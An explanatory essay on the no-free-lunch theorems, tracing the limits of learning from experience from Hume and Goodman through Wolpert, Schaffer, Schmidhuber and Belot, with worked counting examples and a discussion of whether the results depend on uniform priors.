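# The no-free-lunch limit on learning from experience

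## What does it mean to say that experience can be useless?

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results showing, roughly, that for someone who assumes nothing about the world, past observations are no guide to new cases, and no way of learning beats blind guessing on average. David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, proved the best-known versions in the 1990s, first for machine learning and then, with William Macready, for search and optimisation. Cullen Schaffer published a closely related result in 1994, which he called a conservation law. By Wolpert's account, the phrase "no free lunch" came from the computer scientist David Haussler. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) described the theorems as a formal version of worries about inductive inference that go back at least to David Hume. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised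 Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) quote two computer scientists who rank the theorems among the most important results in statistical learning, but argue that the usual interpretation of them is wrong.

A street lamp runs on a timer, and somebody checks it every eight hours, writing 1 if it is lit and 0 if it is not. The record runs 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0. A person who has read three hundred entries can predict the next one, and will keep being right for as long as the timer works. If the zeros and ones came from tossing a fair coin instead, a person who had read three hundred of them would be right about the next one half the time, the same as a person who had read none.

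Experience can be useless in the sense that the facts it supplies have no bearing on unobserved cases. The coin-watcher knows three hundred true facts about the coin's past, but none of them helps predict toss 301, and a cleverer method of analysing them would not change that. Unlike the coin's record, the lamp's has a regularity, a dependence between observed and unobserved cases that somebody could exploit. Experience can also do harm. If an electrician resets the lamp's timer after entry 300, someone who studied the record may well predict worse than someone who guesses.

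### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

Even the lamp's record does not logically determine entry 301. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, David Hume asked what justifies inferring that bread will nourish us tomorrow from the fact that it has so far. He argued that logic alone cannot justify this, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. We can conceive of the sun failing to rise, or of something that falls from the clouds, looks like snow and tastes of salt. Experience cannot justify the inference either, because anyone who argues that the future will resemble the past because it always has is already assuming that resemblance, and so is "going in a circle". Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the missing premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed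 ones, the Uniformity Principle. Hume thought people expect bread to nourish them out of habit rather than reasoning, and he never suggested that they should stop.

One reply to Hume is that even if nobody can prove that the next loaf will nourish, pure reasoning might still establish that it very probably will. Henderson describes several attempts of this kind. The no-free-lunch theorems bear on this reply because, if we count all the ways the unseen cases could turn out, the next loaf nourishes in half of them. To say that it will probably nourish, we have to give more weight to the orderly possibilities, and logic alone does not provide that weighting.

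The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even if we grant the Uniformity Principle, it settles little. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future date *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a gemologist whose notebook is full of green emeralds, all examined before *t*. Every emerald in the notebook is therefore also grue. The first emerald examined after *t* will be green if it resembles the past ones in being green, but blue if it resembles them in being grue. We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since a speaker who had grown up with "grue" and its companion "bleen" (the same definition with the colours swapped) would need to mention a date to define "green".

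So "the future resembles the past" is empty until somebody says in which respect. (Hume noticed something similar when he remarked that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same.) Goodman's own answer was that people prefer "green" because they have used it in far more past predictions, which again describes a habit. He was trying to separate proper extrapolations from improper ones, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, cover all extrapolations alike, including a rule that goes from green emeralds to blue ones.

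### The basic terms

An *environment* is whatever determines the outcomes a learner meets. It can be a sequence, like the lamp's record; a function that assigns an outcome to each possible case; or, if chance is involved, a probability distribution. The choice is mostly a matter of convenience, since Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can restate any problem of inductive inference as predicting how a sequence continues.

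A *learner* is any rule that turns past observations into predictions or actions, even if it performs badly or ignores the observations entirely. In an example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, someone eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, before tasting it, whether it will be tasty. Over three mornings there are 2³ = 8 possible environments. A learner needs a prediction for the first morning, for the second morning after either outcome, and for the third morning after any of four histories. That makes seven situations with two possible predictions each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 learners. One predicts that every run will continue, another predicts that every run will end, and a third predicts "tasty" each morning whatever happened before. Anything a designer knows in advance has to be built into the rule, because the rule's only input is the data.

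A *prior* is a probability distribution over environments that someone holds before seeing any data. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, and someone draws one without knowing which it is. Before the first toss, heads and tails are equally likely. After a single head, the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The tosses of either coin don't influence one another, but past tosses are useful because they are evidence about which coin was drawn. If the coin is known to be fair, past tosses don't help predict the next one, because there is nothing left to learn about the coin. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the prior to the axioms of a deductive theory, because the rules of inference work on it but do not produce it.

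A *uniform average* gives every possible environment the same weight, so each of the eight histories in the oatmeal example would get a weight of 1/8. This is a much stronger assumption than it sounds. A fair coin gives every string of a given length the same chance, so averaging over all strings with equal weight is the same calculation as assuming a fair coin. Three heads in a row then have a probability of 12.5%, compared with 36.5% under the prior for the two bent coins. An online explainer, *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, presents the same idea as a quiz. The quizmaster fills in a secret table by rolling a die once for each entry, asks for the value of one entry, and then offers "hints" by reading out others. The hints are true, but they don't help anyone guess the entry. People disagree about whether there is good reason to weight environments equally.

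*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner favour some continuations of the data over others that fit equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate it with an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps round at 19 as it wraps round at 12 on a clock. The data are that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Where does 0 go? Nearly everyone will say 0, on the rule *f*(*x*) = *x*. But the rule

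*f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11)

fits the three observations just as perfectly, because the added product vanishes at each of them, and it sends 0 to 9. Nothing in the data favours the plain rule. It is tempting to say that one should prefer polynomials of low degree, and often that works well, but Ebtekar and colleagues note that it would be a disaster for a function as simple as "round down to the nearest ten".

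The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the classic definition of bias in a 1980 report on the need for biases in learning. As Gordon and desJardins quote it, a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. Mitchell argued that a program without a bias cannot get from its examples to a new case, because whatever answer it might give, some other generalisation fits the examples and yields a different one. The term is neutral here. A prior is one way of writing down a bias, but a learner can have a bias even if nobody has written a prior for it. For example, a rule that copies the outcome of the most similar past case is biased by its measure of similarity.

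*Unseen-case error* is the share of wrong predictions on cases absent from the training data, the examples the learner learns from. Wolpert calls this off-training-set error. In a version of the oatmeal example, a bowl is either hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, and these three features determine whether it is tasty. There are eight kinds of bowl. Someone who has tried six of them has two left to predict, so the unseen-case error is 0, 1/2 or 1. If all eight kinds were scored, a learner that only memorised the six would get at least 75% accuracy without generalising at all.

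Most of learning theory, however, scores a learner on all cases, including those it has already seen, because there may still be something to learn about them. If chance plays a part, the same kind of bowl can be tasty on some days and not on others, so the learner still has to estimate how often it is tasty. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think either measure is clearly the right one in that situation. It does matter which measure a given theorem uses.

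The last term is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object on a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program). Three million entries of the lamp's record have a very low complexity, since a program only has to write "100" a million times. Three million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no program much shorter than one that contains the whole list. An object can have low complexity even if an observer sees no pattern in it. The digits of π, for example, pass many statistical tests for randomness, but a short program prints them. No general procedure exists for computing the Kolmogorov complexity of an object.

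The words "on a fixed universal computer" are needed because how short a description can be depends on what the reader, or the machine, already has. Ebtekar and colleagues list several ways of pointing to the text of *Hamlet*: the full text, a compressed file, a one-line command that downloads it, or the words "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who knows the play by heart. Changing the computer changes an object's complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines. That difference is small for very long objects but can account for all of a short object's complexity. Goodman's problem about "green" and "grue" therefore partly remains, because someone still has to choose the language in which description length is measured.

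### Three claims under one name

People use "no free lunch" for at least three different claims, and a good deal turns on which of them is meant.

Wolpert and Schaffer claimed that *all learners are equal on average*: every learner has the same error on unseen cases when that error is averaged uniformly over all environments. If there are two possible outcomes, as with the oatmeal, the average is 1/2, the same as for someone who guesses. The claim depends on weighting all environments equally. It also depends on how mistakes are scored, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it need not hold for measures of loss other than a plain count of errors.

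The weaker claim that *there is no universal learner* means that for every learner there is an environment in which it does badly while some other learner does well. The standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David states this for a learner that has seen no more than half of the possible cases. Doing badly here means having an expected error of about a quarter or more over all cases, seen and unseen, while the other learner makes no errors. The claim doesn't require weighting the environments, so it holds however the dispute about equal weights is resolved. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are willing to defend this weaker claim.

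If all learners are equal on average, then no learner is universal. A learner whose average error is 1/2 must have an error of at least 1/2 in some environment, and a learner that always outputs the correct answers for that environment, whatever the data, has an error of zero there. But the absence of a universal learner does not imply that all learners are equal on average. The philosopher Gordon Belot has studied computable rules for predicting endless binary sequences. He proved that, for various standards of success, every such rule has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in some further environments too. Learners are therefore unequal under those standards, since there are better and better ones but no best one.

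The claim that all search methods are equal on average is about search rather than prediction. A search method looks for a good value of an unknown function, such as the lowest cost, by choosing one point after another at which to evaluate it. The method is judged by the values it finds and does not have to predict anything. Wolpert and Macready proved that every search method performs equally well when performance is averaged uniformly over all functions, counting only evaluations at new points. Wolpert gives the example of someone who wants low values and can choose between a method that always heads downhill and one that always heads uphill. Over all functions, the uphill method's wins and losses against the downhill method balance when each is weighted by its size.

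## Why does the past say nothing about new cases in almost all environments?

The no-free-lunch claims about prediction rest on a fact that takes only a few lines to prove.

### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose an unknown function has *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, and someone has observed its value, without error, at *m* of the inputs. Each of the other *n* − *m* inputs could still have any of the *k* outputs, so *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations. Fixing the output at one unseen input leaves *n* − *m* − 1 inputs free, so *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give that output. This number is the same for every output, so the functions that fit the data are split evenly among the possible outputs at any unseen input.

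Ebtekar and colleagues, who state the result in this form, apply it to their example on the numbers 0 to 18, where 4, 8 and 11 each go to themselves. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit those three observations. About 15 quintillion of them send 0 to 0, as the plain rule *f*(*x*) = *x* does, and exactly as many send 0 to each of the other eighteen values. Cleverer analysis can't help, because the data are identical in all 288 quintillion cases. A learner therefore makes the same prediction for 0 in every case, and whatever it predicts, it is right in one out of nineteen.

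More data doesn't help either. Suppose someone has seen eighteen of the nineteen values, all but the one at 0. Nineteen functions still fit, one for each possible answer. Each observation rules out many functions, but for any unseen input, it rules out the same number for each possible answer.

Testing a rule on fresh data before trusting it does not get around this limit. Ebtekar and colleagues consider someone who draws a function at random from those that fit, checks it against some held-back cases, discards it if it fails, and repeats. With four held-back cases, each draw has a 1 in 130,321 (19⁴) chance of passing, so enough draws will eventually produce a function that passes. But that function is still random on the twelve inputs used in neither the fitting nor the test, and it has a one in nineteen chance of being right about each of them.

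The candidate rules could instead come from a small, tidy family rather than a lottery. One such family is the 361 straight-line rules *ax* + *b* (with *a* and *b* between 0 and 18), and another is the 361 rules of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*. In either family, two observations are enough to pick out a single rule, so a third observation tests that rule. Given that 4 goes to 4 and 8 goes to 8, the straight-line family yields *f*(*x*) = *x*, and the cubic family yields *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9, which is the odd-looking rule from the previous section, multiplied out. Both rules correctly predict that 11 goes to 11, but they give different values at 0. Most people will feel that somebody rigged the cubic family, and Ebtekar and colleagues did in fact build it from the odd-looking rule. But they ask what makes it more rigged than the straight-line family, apart from our liking for straight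 lines, and the three observations don't answer that question.

### Three mornings of oatmeal

The count above covers one new case at a time. A learner's record over many cases is just as even across all possible histories, and the oatmeal example is small enough to check this by hand. The table takes three of the 128 learners, all of which guess "tasty" on the first morning, and lists how many of each learner's three guesses are wrong in each of the eight possible histories (T for tasty, N for not tasty).

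| History | "Every run continues" | "Every run ends" | "Always tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Every column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the same pattern holds for all 128 learners. Each has an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one, for an average of 1/2. The learners differ only in which histories they do well in.

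For any learner, exactly one history produces each pattern of hits and misses. To produce hit, miss, hit, the oatmeal must turn out as the learner guessed on the first morning, the other way on the second, and as guessed on the third. The eight possible histories therefore match the eight possible patterns one to one, so every learner has one history with no misses, three with one miss, three with two misses, and one with three misses.

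The same argument holds for any number of mornings. Over twenty mornings there are 1,048,576 possible histories, and every learner gets at least fifteen guesses right in exactly 21,700 of them, or about 2%, even a learner that guesses "tasty" every day without looking at the record. High success rates become rarer over longer runs. A learner is right at least 60% of the time in 38% of ten-morning histories, about 3% of hundred-morning histories, and fewer than one in a billion thousand-morning histories.

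In its plainest sense, "almost all environments" means a very large share of a finite list of possible environments, each counted once. For a single yes-or-no case, every learner is right in half the environments, so the phrase does not apply. It applies only over a long run of cases, where a given learner does noticeably better than guessing in almost none of the environments.

A learner can also give probabilities instead of flat guesses. If its error is the probability it put on the wrong outcome, Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that a cautious forecaster does very well or very badly in fewer histories, but its error still averages 1/2. Wolpert (1995) found that some learners do beat others if the errors are squared. A forecaster who always says "50%" then has an error of 1/4 every time, while one who is always certain has an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages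 1/2. But the forecaster who always says "50%" wins by hedging and ignores the past completely. Wolpert also showed that, even under such measures, any algorithm does only as well on average as a "randomized" version of itself.

### The theorems of Wolpert and Schaffer

Wolpert and Schaffer studied classification, where a learner sees some labelled examples and has to label others. The eight kinds of oatmeal bowl from the previous section allow 2⁸ = 256 possible environments. Once the learner has tried six kinds, four environments remain possible. Whatever it predicts for the last two kinds, it gets both right in one of the four environments, one right in two, and neither right in one, so its average unseen-case error is 1/2. The average is the same for each of the 64 ways the first six bowls could have turned out, so it is also 1/2 over all 256 environments.

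The theorem also covers chance, in which case an environment is a probability distribution. For every environment in which a learner's prediction about an unseen kind of bowl is wrong 20% of the time, there is a mirror image in which the same prediction is wrong 80% of the time. If all these environments have equal weight, the average error is again 1/2. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald state the resulting theorem, every learner has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on unseen cases whenever there are fewer training examples than possible inputs.

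In one of the two original papers, *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, Schaffer (1994) wrote that positive performance in some learning situations is balanced by an equal amount of negative performance in others. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, quoted the law as "generalization is a zero-sum enterprise". In the other original paper, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) compared two algorithms at a time. Loosely speaking, for any algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected error on unseen cases in as many environments as B does. The same holds for priors over environments.

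When there are two outcomes and no noise, Wolpert's version has a simple proof. If algorithm A beats algorithm B in some environment, reversing the true answer in every unseen case where they disagree creates an environment in which B beats A by the same margin. The training data haven't changed, so both algorithms make the same predictions, but the reversal switches which one is right in each of those cases. Reversing the same answers again restores the original environment, so each environment in which A wins pairs with exactly one in which B wins.

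Wolpert illustrates the theorem with a deliberately counterintuitive example. Cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between methods, holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that makes the most errors. By the theorem, as many environments favour anti-cross-validation as favour cross-validation. Wolpert adds in his 1995 paper that cross-validation may still do better on a minimax comparison, which looks at worst cases instead of averages. But expecting it to do better on average requires an assumption about the environment. Wolpert had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*. He argued that pure reasoning can't connect a good fit on the training data to low error elsewhere, so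 relying on such a fit means assuming something about the physical universe.

This result is compatible with learning theory, which offers guarantees for learners that choose from a small family of rules. Wolpert denied that a low training error, a large training set and a family with a small Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension (a measure of how many different patterns the family can fit) together imply that the error on unseen cases is probably small. The 361 straight-line rules show how Wolpert and learning theory can both be right. Suppose we draw a function on the numbers 0 to 18 completely at random and look at ten of its values. The chance that any straight-line rule fits all ten is about 1 in 17 billion, so a person who uses this family will hardly ever be fooled by a perfect fit, which is the kind of thing learning theory promises. But if such a fit does occur, the other nine values are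 still random, and the rule has a one in nineteen chance of being right about each of them. The guarantee only limits how often accidental fits occur. To know how much to trust a fit that has occurred, we would also need to know how common straight-line environments are.

*Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* argues from Schaffer's law that a preference for simple hypotheses can help, if at all, only on some subset of the possible learning tasks. How many of the possible tasks have a simple hypothesis to find?

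### Most environments have no short description

For every history, some learner predicts it perfectly. In the oatmeal example, 16 of the 128 learners do so for any given history. One might therefore object that every environment is learnable, and that the only difficulty is choosing the right learner.

Such a learner may be perfect only because the answers happen to be written into it. We can use Kolmogorov complexity to distinguish it from a learner that exploits a simple regularity. A learner that contains a thousand arbitrary answers needs a program about a thousand bits long, while one that exploits a simple regularity can have a much shorter program.

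Another count shows how scarce short programs are. There are 2ᴸ strings of *L* bits. Programs are also strings of bits, so the number of programs shorter than *L* − *c* bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴸ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ᴸ⁻ᶜ − 1. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 2ᶜ of the *L*-bit strings has a program more than *c* bits shorter than itself.

| Bits saved by the shortest program | Share of all strings |
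|---|---|
| More than 1 | Under 1 in 2 |
| More than 10 | Under 1 in 1,024 |
| More than 20 | Under 1 in 1,048,576 |
| More than 100 | Under 1 in 10³⁰ |

These bounds are the same for strings of a thousand bits as for strings of a billion. Suppose a 100-bit program can print three hundred entries of the street lamp's record, which just repeats "100". Fewer than one in 10⁵⁹ of the possible three-hundred-entry records have a program that short. Which strings are compressible depends somewhat on the choice of universal computer, but the bounds don't, because they depend only on how many short programs there can be.

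The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this into an argument about learning. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, a technical report from the Technical University of Munich that he revised in January 1995, asks the reader to imagine learning some relation between strings of bits. The learner gets a training set, and then has to deal with a test set that doesn't overlap with it. The argument goes like this:

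1. For almost all relations, the shortest program that outputs the test set is about as long as the test set itself, because most objects are incompressible.
2. Now let the program read the training set for free. There are still only so many short programs, and with the training set fixed, each of them still outputs at most one test set. So the bounds in the table apply exactly as before.
3. For almost all relations, then, the shortest program for the test set is no shorter with the training set than without it, give or take a constant that doesn't depend on the problem.

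In technical terms, the *mutual algorithmic information* between the two sets is zero up to that constant. This quantity is the number of bits that having one set saves in describing the other. Schmidhuber concluded that in almost all cases the training set contains no clues about the test set.

The argument holds even when the past is perfectly regular. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) gives a version in which the "training set" is the whole history of a universe up to some moment and the "test set" is what comes next. In the lamp example, after three hundred perfectly regular entries there are 2³⁰⁰ ways for the next three hundred to go. Fewer than one in a million of these can be produced by a program shorter than 280 bits, even if the program can read the whole record. The lamp's past regularity does not affect this count. One continuation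 repeats "100" a hundred times, but nearly all the others look like coin tosses.

The same reasoning covers experience with earlier problems. Someone who has solved a hundred problems may hope to do better on the next one by analogy, by reusing a trick, or by having a better idea of which kinds of solution to try first. But those hundred problems and their solutions are just more data for the program to read, and for almost all possible next problems they don't make the shortest program any shorter. Schmidhuber's conclusion was that the problems people think of as typical are very untypical of all well-defined problems, since otherwise none of these habits would work. (His report was mainly about a system that improves its own way of learning, so he had reason to care.)

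We can restate Schmidhuber's argument about program length in terms of correct predictions. Suppose there are a thousand future yes-or-no cases, and call a learner successful if it gets at least 750 of them right. As with the oatmeal, each learner's possible patterns of hits and misses match up one to one with the possible futures. Fewer than 2⁸¹² of these patterns have 250 misses or fewer, so each learner succeeds in fewer than 2⁸¹² of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ futures. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ learners with programs of at most 100 bits. Even if no two of them succeeded in the same future, together they would succeed in fewer than 2⁹¹³ futures, which is less than one in 10²⁶.

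"Almost all" is now a stronger claim, though it still refers to a share of a finite list. In the oatmeal example, we fixed a learner and counted the histories that suit it. Here, someone can pick the best of about 2¹⁰⁰ learners after seeing how every case turned out, and in almost every future even that learner gets fewer than three-quarters of the cases right.

### Sequences that never end

A good method could make many mistakes early on and still settle on the truth eventually, but a fixed number of cases might end before it does. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, considers a record that goes on forever. A learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and predicts each entry before it appears. It succeeds if every prediction is right from some point on, however many mistakes it made before then.

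Even by this generous standard, a learner succeeds on very few sequences. A collection is *countable* if we can arrange its members in a list (first, second, third and so on) and *uncountable* if it is too big for any list. The endless sequences of 0s and 1s are uncountable, because given any list of them, we can construct a sequence that isn't on it by making the new sequence differ from the first one in its first entry, from the second in its second entry, and so on.

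If we start any learner on any finite opening, such as 0110, and keep adding its prediction for the next entry to the string, we get one endless sequence, which we can call the learner's guess from that opening. When the learner succeeds on a sequence, its predictions are all correct after some point, so the sequence is its guess from the opening that ends there. We can list the finite openings, starting with the shortest, so the sequences on which the learner succeeds are countable. Removing them from an uncountable collection of sequences leaves uncountably many on which it fails. For example, the learner that always predicts 1 succeeds on exactly those sequences that contain only 1s after some point.

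Belot also shows that after every finite opening of a sequence, a learner may still go on to succeed or fail. However good its record so far, the learner can't infer from it that it is facing a sequence on which it will succeed. Even if we combine the successes of all computable learners, the sequences on which at least one succeeds still form a countable collection, because there are only countably many computer programs.

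This way of comparing sizes stops working if we relax the standard a little further and say that a learner succeeds if its *share* of wrong predictions shrinks towards zero. The learner may then go on making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. Suppose a sequence has 1s everywhere except at positions 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, which can hold any values. The learner that always predicts 1 succeeds on this sequence, because its share of errors goes to zero however those positions are filled. There are uncountably many ways to fill them, so even this simple learner succeeds on uncountably many sequences. Like every other learner, it also fails on uncountably many, so the successes and the failures are equally numerous.

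Belot therefore uses a different notion of size, from topology, and explains it with a game. Two players build an endless sequence by taking turns to add a finite string of their choice. One player wants the sequence to belong to a certain collection, and the other wants to keep it out. The collection is *meagre* if the second player can keep the sequence out whatever the first player does. Mathematicians treat meagre collections as negligible.

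The sequences on which a learner succeeds by the relaxed standard are meagre, because the spoiling player can keep the share of errors from shrinking to zero. If the string is 1,000 entries long, the spoiler adds another 1,000, each the opposite of what the learner predicts, so at least half of the learner's predictions are now wrong. If the opponent then adds a million entries that the learner predicts perfectly, the spoiler adds slightly more than a million that it gets wrong. The spoiler can do this on every turn, so the share of errors keeps returning to at least half.

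The limit remains even if we assume that the sequence comes from a computer program, but showing this takes a different measure of size. The successes and failures of any computable learner are then both countable, and by a theorem of Wacław Sierpiński they have the same topological structure, so neither counting nor topology can show that one set is larger. Belot separates them by adding a condition to meagreness that, in effect, requires a program to be able to work out the spoiler's moves. By that measure, a computable learner's successes are negligible even among computable sequences. (For the strict standard of success, Belot credits the result to Lance Fortnow and colleagues.) So an environment may be completely lawful, in the sense that a finite program generates all of it, and a given learner may still never learn it.

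"Almost all" needs several senses because an endless collection of environments has no shares until somebody assigns weights, whereas on a finite list we can count each environment once and work out a share. Belot wanted results that don't depend on any choice of weights, which is why his title includes the word "absolutely". What a typical failure looks like depends on the sense we choose. If we weight the sequences as a fair coin would, then with probability one a learner's share of errors settles down to exactly one half. In the topological sense, the sequences on which this happens are negligible. A spoiler can add long stretches that the learner predicts perfectly and then even longer stretches that it gets entirely wrong, so on a topologically typical sequence the share of errors swings forever between nearly zero and nearly one.

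A collection can also be countable and meagre without being improbable. The set of computable sequences is both countable and meagre, but it has a probability of one for anyone who is certain that some program generates the environment.

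## Does the result depend on treating all environments as equally likely?

Wolpert and Schaffer give every environment the same weight when they claim that all learners are equal on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue, correctly, that these equal weights already amount to assuming that learning is impossible, so the conclusion is unsurprising. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies, also correctly, that rejecting equal weights does not show that any particular learner is better than guessing.

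### What equal weights assume

Giving equal weight to all 256 environments is the same as tossing a fair coin to decide whether each of the eight kinds of oatmeal bowl is tasty. The tosses are independent, so after seven kinds have turned out tasty, the chance that the eighth is tasty is still one half.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this observation back at least to the logician George Boole in 1854. They also quote the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wrote in 1950 that such a weighting amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". Rao, Gordon and Spears found that Schaffer's conservation law depends on the same weighting. If both answers count equally for any single unseen case, a prediction is wrong half the time, and the law follows.

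Someone who weights all histories equally holds a very firm opinion, though it can look like having none. Before the first morning, they are already almost certain that the oatmeal will be tasty on between 40% and 60% of the next thousand mornings. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz points out that, for infinite sequences, equal weights give a probability of one that no computer program generates the sequence.

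There is also more than one way to treat possibilities equally. Over three mornings, the number of tasty mornings can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Suppose we give each number a weight of 1/4 and divide that weight evenly among the histories with that many tasty mornings. TTT and NNN then get 1/4 each, and the other six histories get 1/12 each. After two tasty mornings, the chance of a third is 3/4. On average, the learner that expects every run to continue makes 1.17 wrong guesses out of three, "always tasty" makes 1.5, and the learner that expects every run to end makes 1.83. With equal weights on the eight histories, all three learners average 1.5.

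Schurz prefers weights of this second kind, which are uniform over frequencies rather than patterns. Wolpert objects that statistical physics rests on equal weights for patterns, such as the arrangements of tiny magnets in a piece of iron, and that thousands of experiments have confirmed it. Those experiments are good evidence about iron, but physicists use equal weights for systems whose laws they already know, and they trust the weights because of past experiments. The success of these weights in physics therefore doesn't show how to weight environments before we have any experience.

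Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption behind the theorems misguided. They ask whether, after seeing only black ravens, anyone really thinks the next one is as likely to be white, or half black and half white, as black. They reject the assumption because our world is "massively structured" and exploiting its structure works well. Few people would disagree, but we know this from experience, so using it to answer Hume is circular. Their argument shows that nobody believes in equal weights, but not by pure reasoning that equal weights are wrong.

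### Wolpert's average over priors

Wolpert says that the theorems use equal weights only as a tool, not as a recommendation. We calculate a learner's expected error by multiplying its error in each environment by that environment's probability and adding up the results. (The figure of 1.17 above is such a sum.) The errors depend only on the learner, and the probabilities depend only on the world. A learner does well if its errors are low where the probabilities are high, which Wolpert calls being "aligned" with the world. Knowing that the probabilities are unequal isn't enough to show that a learner is aligned.

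Some unequal weights even favor learners that seem perverse. Suppose we know that exactly four of the eight bowls are tasty, and that all 70 ways of choosing those four are equally likely. After three tasty bowls, only one of the remaining five is tasty, so each has a 1/5 chance of being the tasty one. One learner predicts whatever outcome has been more common so far, and another predicts the opposite. Cross-validation on the three tasty bowls would choose the first learner, whose prediction for the next bowl would be wrong four times out of five. Anti-cross-validation would choose the second and be right four times out of five.

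Wolpert uses the same two learners to show the reverse. If the only possible environments are "every bowl is tasty" and "no bowl is tasty", anti-cross-validation is always wrong about new bowls. Neither example weights all 256 environments equally, so merely denying that the weights are equal doesn't establish which example is closer to the truth.

Wolpert generalises this point by averaging over priors instead of environments. A prior over the 256 environments is a list of 256 weights that add up to 1. If all such lists count equally, every environment has the same average weight, 1/256. Expected error is a weighted sum, so its average over all priors equals the uniform average, which is 1/2 for every learner. Therefore, if learner A beats learner B under some priors, B must beat A under others by enough to cancel A's advantage on average.

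A case with two environments shows the strength and weakness of this argument. A prior is then a single number *p*, the probability of environment 1. Suppose learner A has an error of 10% in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2, and learner B has the reverse. A is better when *p* is above one half and B is better when it is below. A's advantage at any value of *p* equals B's advantage at 1 − *p*, so in that sense "as many priors" favour A as favour B. But this counts all values of *p* equally, and someone who finds environment 1 far more plausible has no reason to do that. For a single problem, weighting every value of *p* equally leads to exactly the same expectations as being sure that *p* is one half.

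Sterkenburg and Grünwald make this objection, saying that the worry about equal weights returns one level up. They also ask what a probability distribution over environments represents. If it describes someone's degrees of belief, philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that logic singles out the uniform distribution. If it describes objective chances, as Wolpert seems to have had in mind in the 1990s, Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to think that the universe has such a distribution.

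Wolpert's claims have varied in strength. In 1992, he wrote that nobody can rule out a completely random universe by pure reasoning. By 1996, he was arguing that there are no distinctions between learners before any data come in, and that uniform distributions are "the average case". Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the earlier claim is weaker, because it implies only that learners might be equally good, as far as logic can show. In his 2021 paper, Wolpert calls it a category error to read any belief about the world into the theorems. Read without such a belief, the theorems are hard to dispute, but they also give nobody a reason to expect cross-validation and anti-cross-validation to do equally well.

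Each side has said that the other bears the burden of proof, and I think the answer depends on who is making a claim. A person who says that a learner will work owes us a reason to expect environments that suit it. A person who says that it will do no better than its opposite owes us a reason for equal weights. The computer scientists Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, separate two assumptions that help here. The "weak assumption of machine learning" is that the problems we meet do not come from a uniform distribution. The "strong assumption" is that we know their distribution, at least to a useful approximation and perhaps only implicitly. The critics' examples support the weak assumption, while choosing a learner for the world at large takes something like the strong one. (Sterkenburg and Grünwald themselves would rather justify learners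 relative to a stated model.)

### When are all search methods equal?

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all functions with a given finite set of inputs and possible values. Their theorem holds for any score that depends only on the list of values found, such as the lowest value so far.

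The proof is close to the one for predictions about oatmeal. Suppose a method keeps going until it has tried every input. It always starts at the same input, and the values it has seen determine which input it tries next. Anyone who knows the method can therefore work out the whole function from the list of values, so no two functions produce the same list. Since there are as many possible lists as functions, each list comes up exactly once. This is true of every method, so any score based on the list has the same average over all functions, whichever method is used. Methods that choose at random are mixtures of these, so the result covers them too.

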